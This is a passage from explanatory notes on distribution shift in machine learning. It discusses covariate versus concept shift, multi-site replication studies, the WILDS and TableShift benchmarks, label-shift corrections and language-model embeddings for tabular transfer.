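Besides predicting individual labels, source data can be used to predict whether a training programme that worked in one city will work in another. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) studies this problem using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. Together, the projects provide 680 studies from 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. The laboratories followed the same procedures as closely as they could, so differences in measurement are unlikely to explain much of the variation in results.

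The researchers treated each site in turn as the source and every other site that had tested the same hypothesis as a target. They built 95% prediction intervals for each target's estimate from the source's results and the target participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, income, education and political views. If covariate shift held, about 95% of the intervals should have contained the target's estimate.

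Two standard ways of adjusting for the participants' characteristics both gave intervals that missed the target estimate too often. Sometimes they missed it more often than intervals that assumed no shift at all, because the adjustment underestimated the remaining uncertainty. Adjusting also did not always bring the source estimate closer to the target's, even in one project whose organisers had invited laboratories because they expected the original results to hold there.

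Jin and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis of welfare-to-work experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which changes in the recorded inputs explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. These results suggest that concept shift is much larger than covariate shift, but concept shift was often the smaller of the two when measured differently.

The difference comes from the units, because Jin and colleagues divide each shift by the standard deviation of the quantity that moves. For concept shift, they take the average change in the outcome that the recorded inputs don't explain and divide it by the standard deviation of that unexplained part in the source. For covariate shift, they divide the difference in each input's average by that input's standard deviation, then take the root mean square over all inputs.

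If the inputs explain only a small share of the difference in an outcome between two cities, that may mean only that the recorded inputs are poor predictors. Suppose the part of the outcome that the inputs explain has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the rest has a standard deviation of 15 points. In a new city, the explained part moves by 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.3 points, and the rest moves by 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 points. The inputs then explain only 9% of the difference between the cities, although the standardised covariate shift is larger than the concept shift.

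In both projects, the standardised covariate shift was larger than the concept shift in most comparisons. The two tended to rise together, and shifts were usually larger between a US site and a site outside the country than between two US sites. Covariate shift can be measured without target outcomes, so Jin and colleagues use it as an estimated upper limit on concept shift. Intervals based on this limit contained the target estimate about as often as they should. Intervals that allowed for the worst possible concept shift were also reliable when the strength of that shift was set correctly, but they were much wider.

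### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random differences separate one site from another. For example, we can divide the source population into 100 equally large cells, each containing people who are alike in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. We then form the target population by giving each cell an independent random weight, such as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The target has more of some kinds of people and fewer of others, but the weights do not depend on any characteristic.

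With many cells, the average of any characteristic moves by an approximately normal amount. Its typical size, in standard deviations, is δ, where

δ² = (variance of the weights) / (number of cells × squared mean weight)

Here δ² is 0.25/100, so δ is 0.05. (The paper uses the mean squared weight instead of the variance, but the mean squared weight would produce a shift even if all the weights were equal.) The same δ applies to recorded and unrecorded characteristics, so how far the recorded ones moved indicates how far the unrecorded ones are likely to have moved.

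The model also explains why the concept shift was often the smaller of the two. In an experiment, part of the variation in the measured effect comes from who happened to receive the treatment. This part doesn't shift, because the experimenters assign treatment at random with the same probabilities at every site. It still adds to the standard deviation that Jin and colleagues divide by, which makes the standardised concept shift smaller. Sampling error adds to both measures.

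They limit their conclusions to projects like these, where experimenters try to keep conditions the same and the remaining differences are unplanned. The model may not apply if one study recruits university students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. Hidden selection can also break the limit completely. In the employment example, a change in the mix of hidden groups can lower the rate for a record from 54% to 36% without changing the recorded inputs. The covariate shift is zero, but the rate has moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

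The measure is also less informative for classification than for estimating an average. Target D swaps the labels but leaves the inputs and class shares unchanged. The average unexplained change and the standardised concept shift are therefore both zero, even though the source rule's error has risen to 84.1%.

### Images: stable labels and moving inputs

Covariate shift is more credible for ordinary photographs, since the annotator sees the same image as the model. The changes are in the background, the lighting or the camera. *Week 2* therefore predicts mostly changes in the inputs for images, but changes in both the inputs and the labelling rule for tables.

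*WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets first released in 2020, contains many shifts of this kind. Its tasks include finding tumours in tissue images from new hospitals and identifying animals in photos from new camera traps. On every dataset, models with standard training were substantially less accurate outside their training domains. Transfer can therefore be hard even when the labelling rule is stable, because a model can learn the wrong rule for images it rarely saw.

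The argument is weaker when the image doesn't determine the label. *WILDS* also includes the task of estimating poverty from satellite images, where similar-looking roofs could belong to richer households in one country than in another. The missing information then causes concept shift, just as a missing column in a table does.

Concept shift can also appear in a network's features even when the images themselves have stable labels. Cai and colleagues tested their method on a *WILDS* task, classifying land use from satellite images, using the features of two networks, one with standard training and one with domain-adversarial training. The training images date from before 2013, and the target images date from 2016 or later and have a different mix of regions.

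For the standard network, changes in the distribution of the features accounted for most of the loss. Adversarial training reduced this part but increased the part due to concept shift given the features, and the network was no more accurate on the target. Alignment therefore failed in a real application in the way the counterexamples predict.

### When class shares change along with everything else

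Label shift is rarely the only change in real data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. They expect almost all real shifts to mix changes in the inputs, the class shares and the labelling rule. The best ordinary tree-based model lost 34.5 points when predicting pupils' answers at new schools, but only 1.25 when predicting income in new regions. The size of the loss also depends on which domains are compared. On a similar income task, Liu and colleagues found a loss of 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico.

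Across 19 methods, source accuracy and the change in class shares together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the change in class shares is the same for all methods on a given task and so takes only 15 different values. Gardner and colleagues also found a fairly strong linear relation between source and target accuracy, while Liu and colleagues did not. The two results are compatible because some of the 15 tasks are easier than others in both domains, which is enough to create a trend across tasks even if source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly within a task.

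Methods designed for label shift didn't remove the losses, but the benchmark didn't test the confusion-matrix method. It gives learners no information about the target, not even unlabelled inputs, so they couldn't estimate the new class shares. The label-shift methods it tested are meant to prepare a model during training for any change in the shares. Other robust methods sometimes reduced the losses, but doing so lowered accuracy in the source.

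Even with target inputs, a label-shift correction can go wrong, as it did on target C. Suppose that class 1 also falls from 50% to 30% there, while the faulty instrument still adds 1 to every input. The source rule now predicts class 1 for 64.3% of inputs, so the confusion-matrix method estimates its share as

(0.643 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.71

A disease that has become rarer therefore appears to have become more common. A correction that attributes the whole change to the instrument is also wrong. It estimates the added constant as 0.6 instead of 1, because the smaller share of class 1 lowers the average input.

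The same problem occurs with camera trap images. A new location can differ in which animals appear and in what proportions, as well as in vegetation and light. Matching the overall feature distribution would then confuse changes in the animals with changes in the scenery, as the theory of alignment under unequal class proportions predicts.

### Pretrained models

Larger and more varied training data has helped with many real shifts. *Week 2* reports that it has done so more consistently than methods built on an assumption about the shift, though the right data can be expensive for uses such as medicine. When the inputs change, varied data helps because more of the new images or text resemble something the model was trained on. The 2026 experiments by Tran and colleagues on reviews and financial news fit this explanation, since alignment seemed to help only where the pretrained model covered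 the target poorly.

Concept shift is harder to remove this way. If identical records have an employment rate of 54% in one state and 36% in another, no model can give the right probability in both from the record alone, however much text it was trained on. It also needs information about the state, and a language model might have learned some of this, such as which states have older populations or weaker economies.

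Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote each census record as text, such as a list of someone's age, job and education, and used a language model to turn it into a vector of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network on the vectors from one state and applied it to those from another. They did this for the three census tasks from Liu and colleagues and every ordered pair of 51 domains (the 50 states and one other territory or district), for a total of 7,650 transfers.

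The table shows how often the language-model approach beat every method that used the ordinary tabular data. It counts only transfers where the best method led by more than one percentage point.

| Task | No training on target labels | Training on 32 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

Even the results in the first column relied on 32 target labels to choose the settings, so they don't measure transfer without labels. On the insurance task, training on 32 target labels improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 transfers with the worst concept shift. Adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy raised the average F1 score by a further 1.4 points. The description is the same for everyone in a state, so it cannot identify which hidden group a person belongs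 to, but it can provide some information about the mix of groups in the state.

The approach also did better than GPT-4o mini prompted with 32 labelled target examples. That comparison is from October 2024, and current models are far more capable, so it is weak evidence of how the two methods would rank today. A stronger model could make better use of a state's description, but if the description omits the relevant difference, the model would still have to guess the mix or learn it from target labels.
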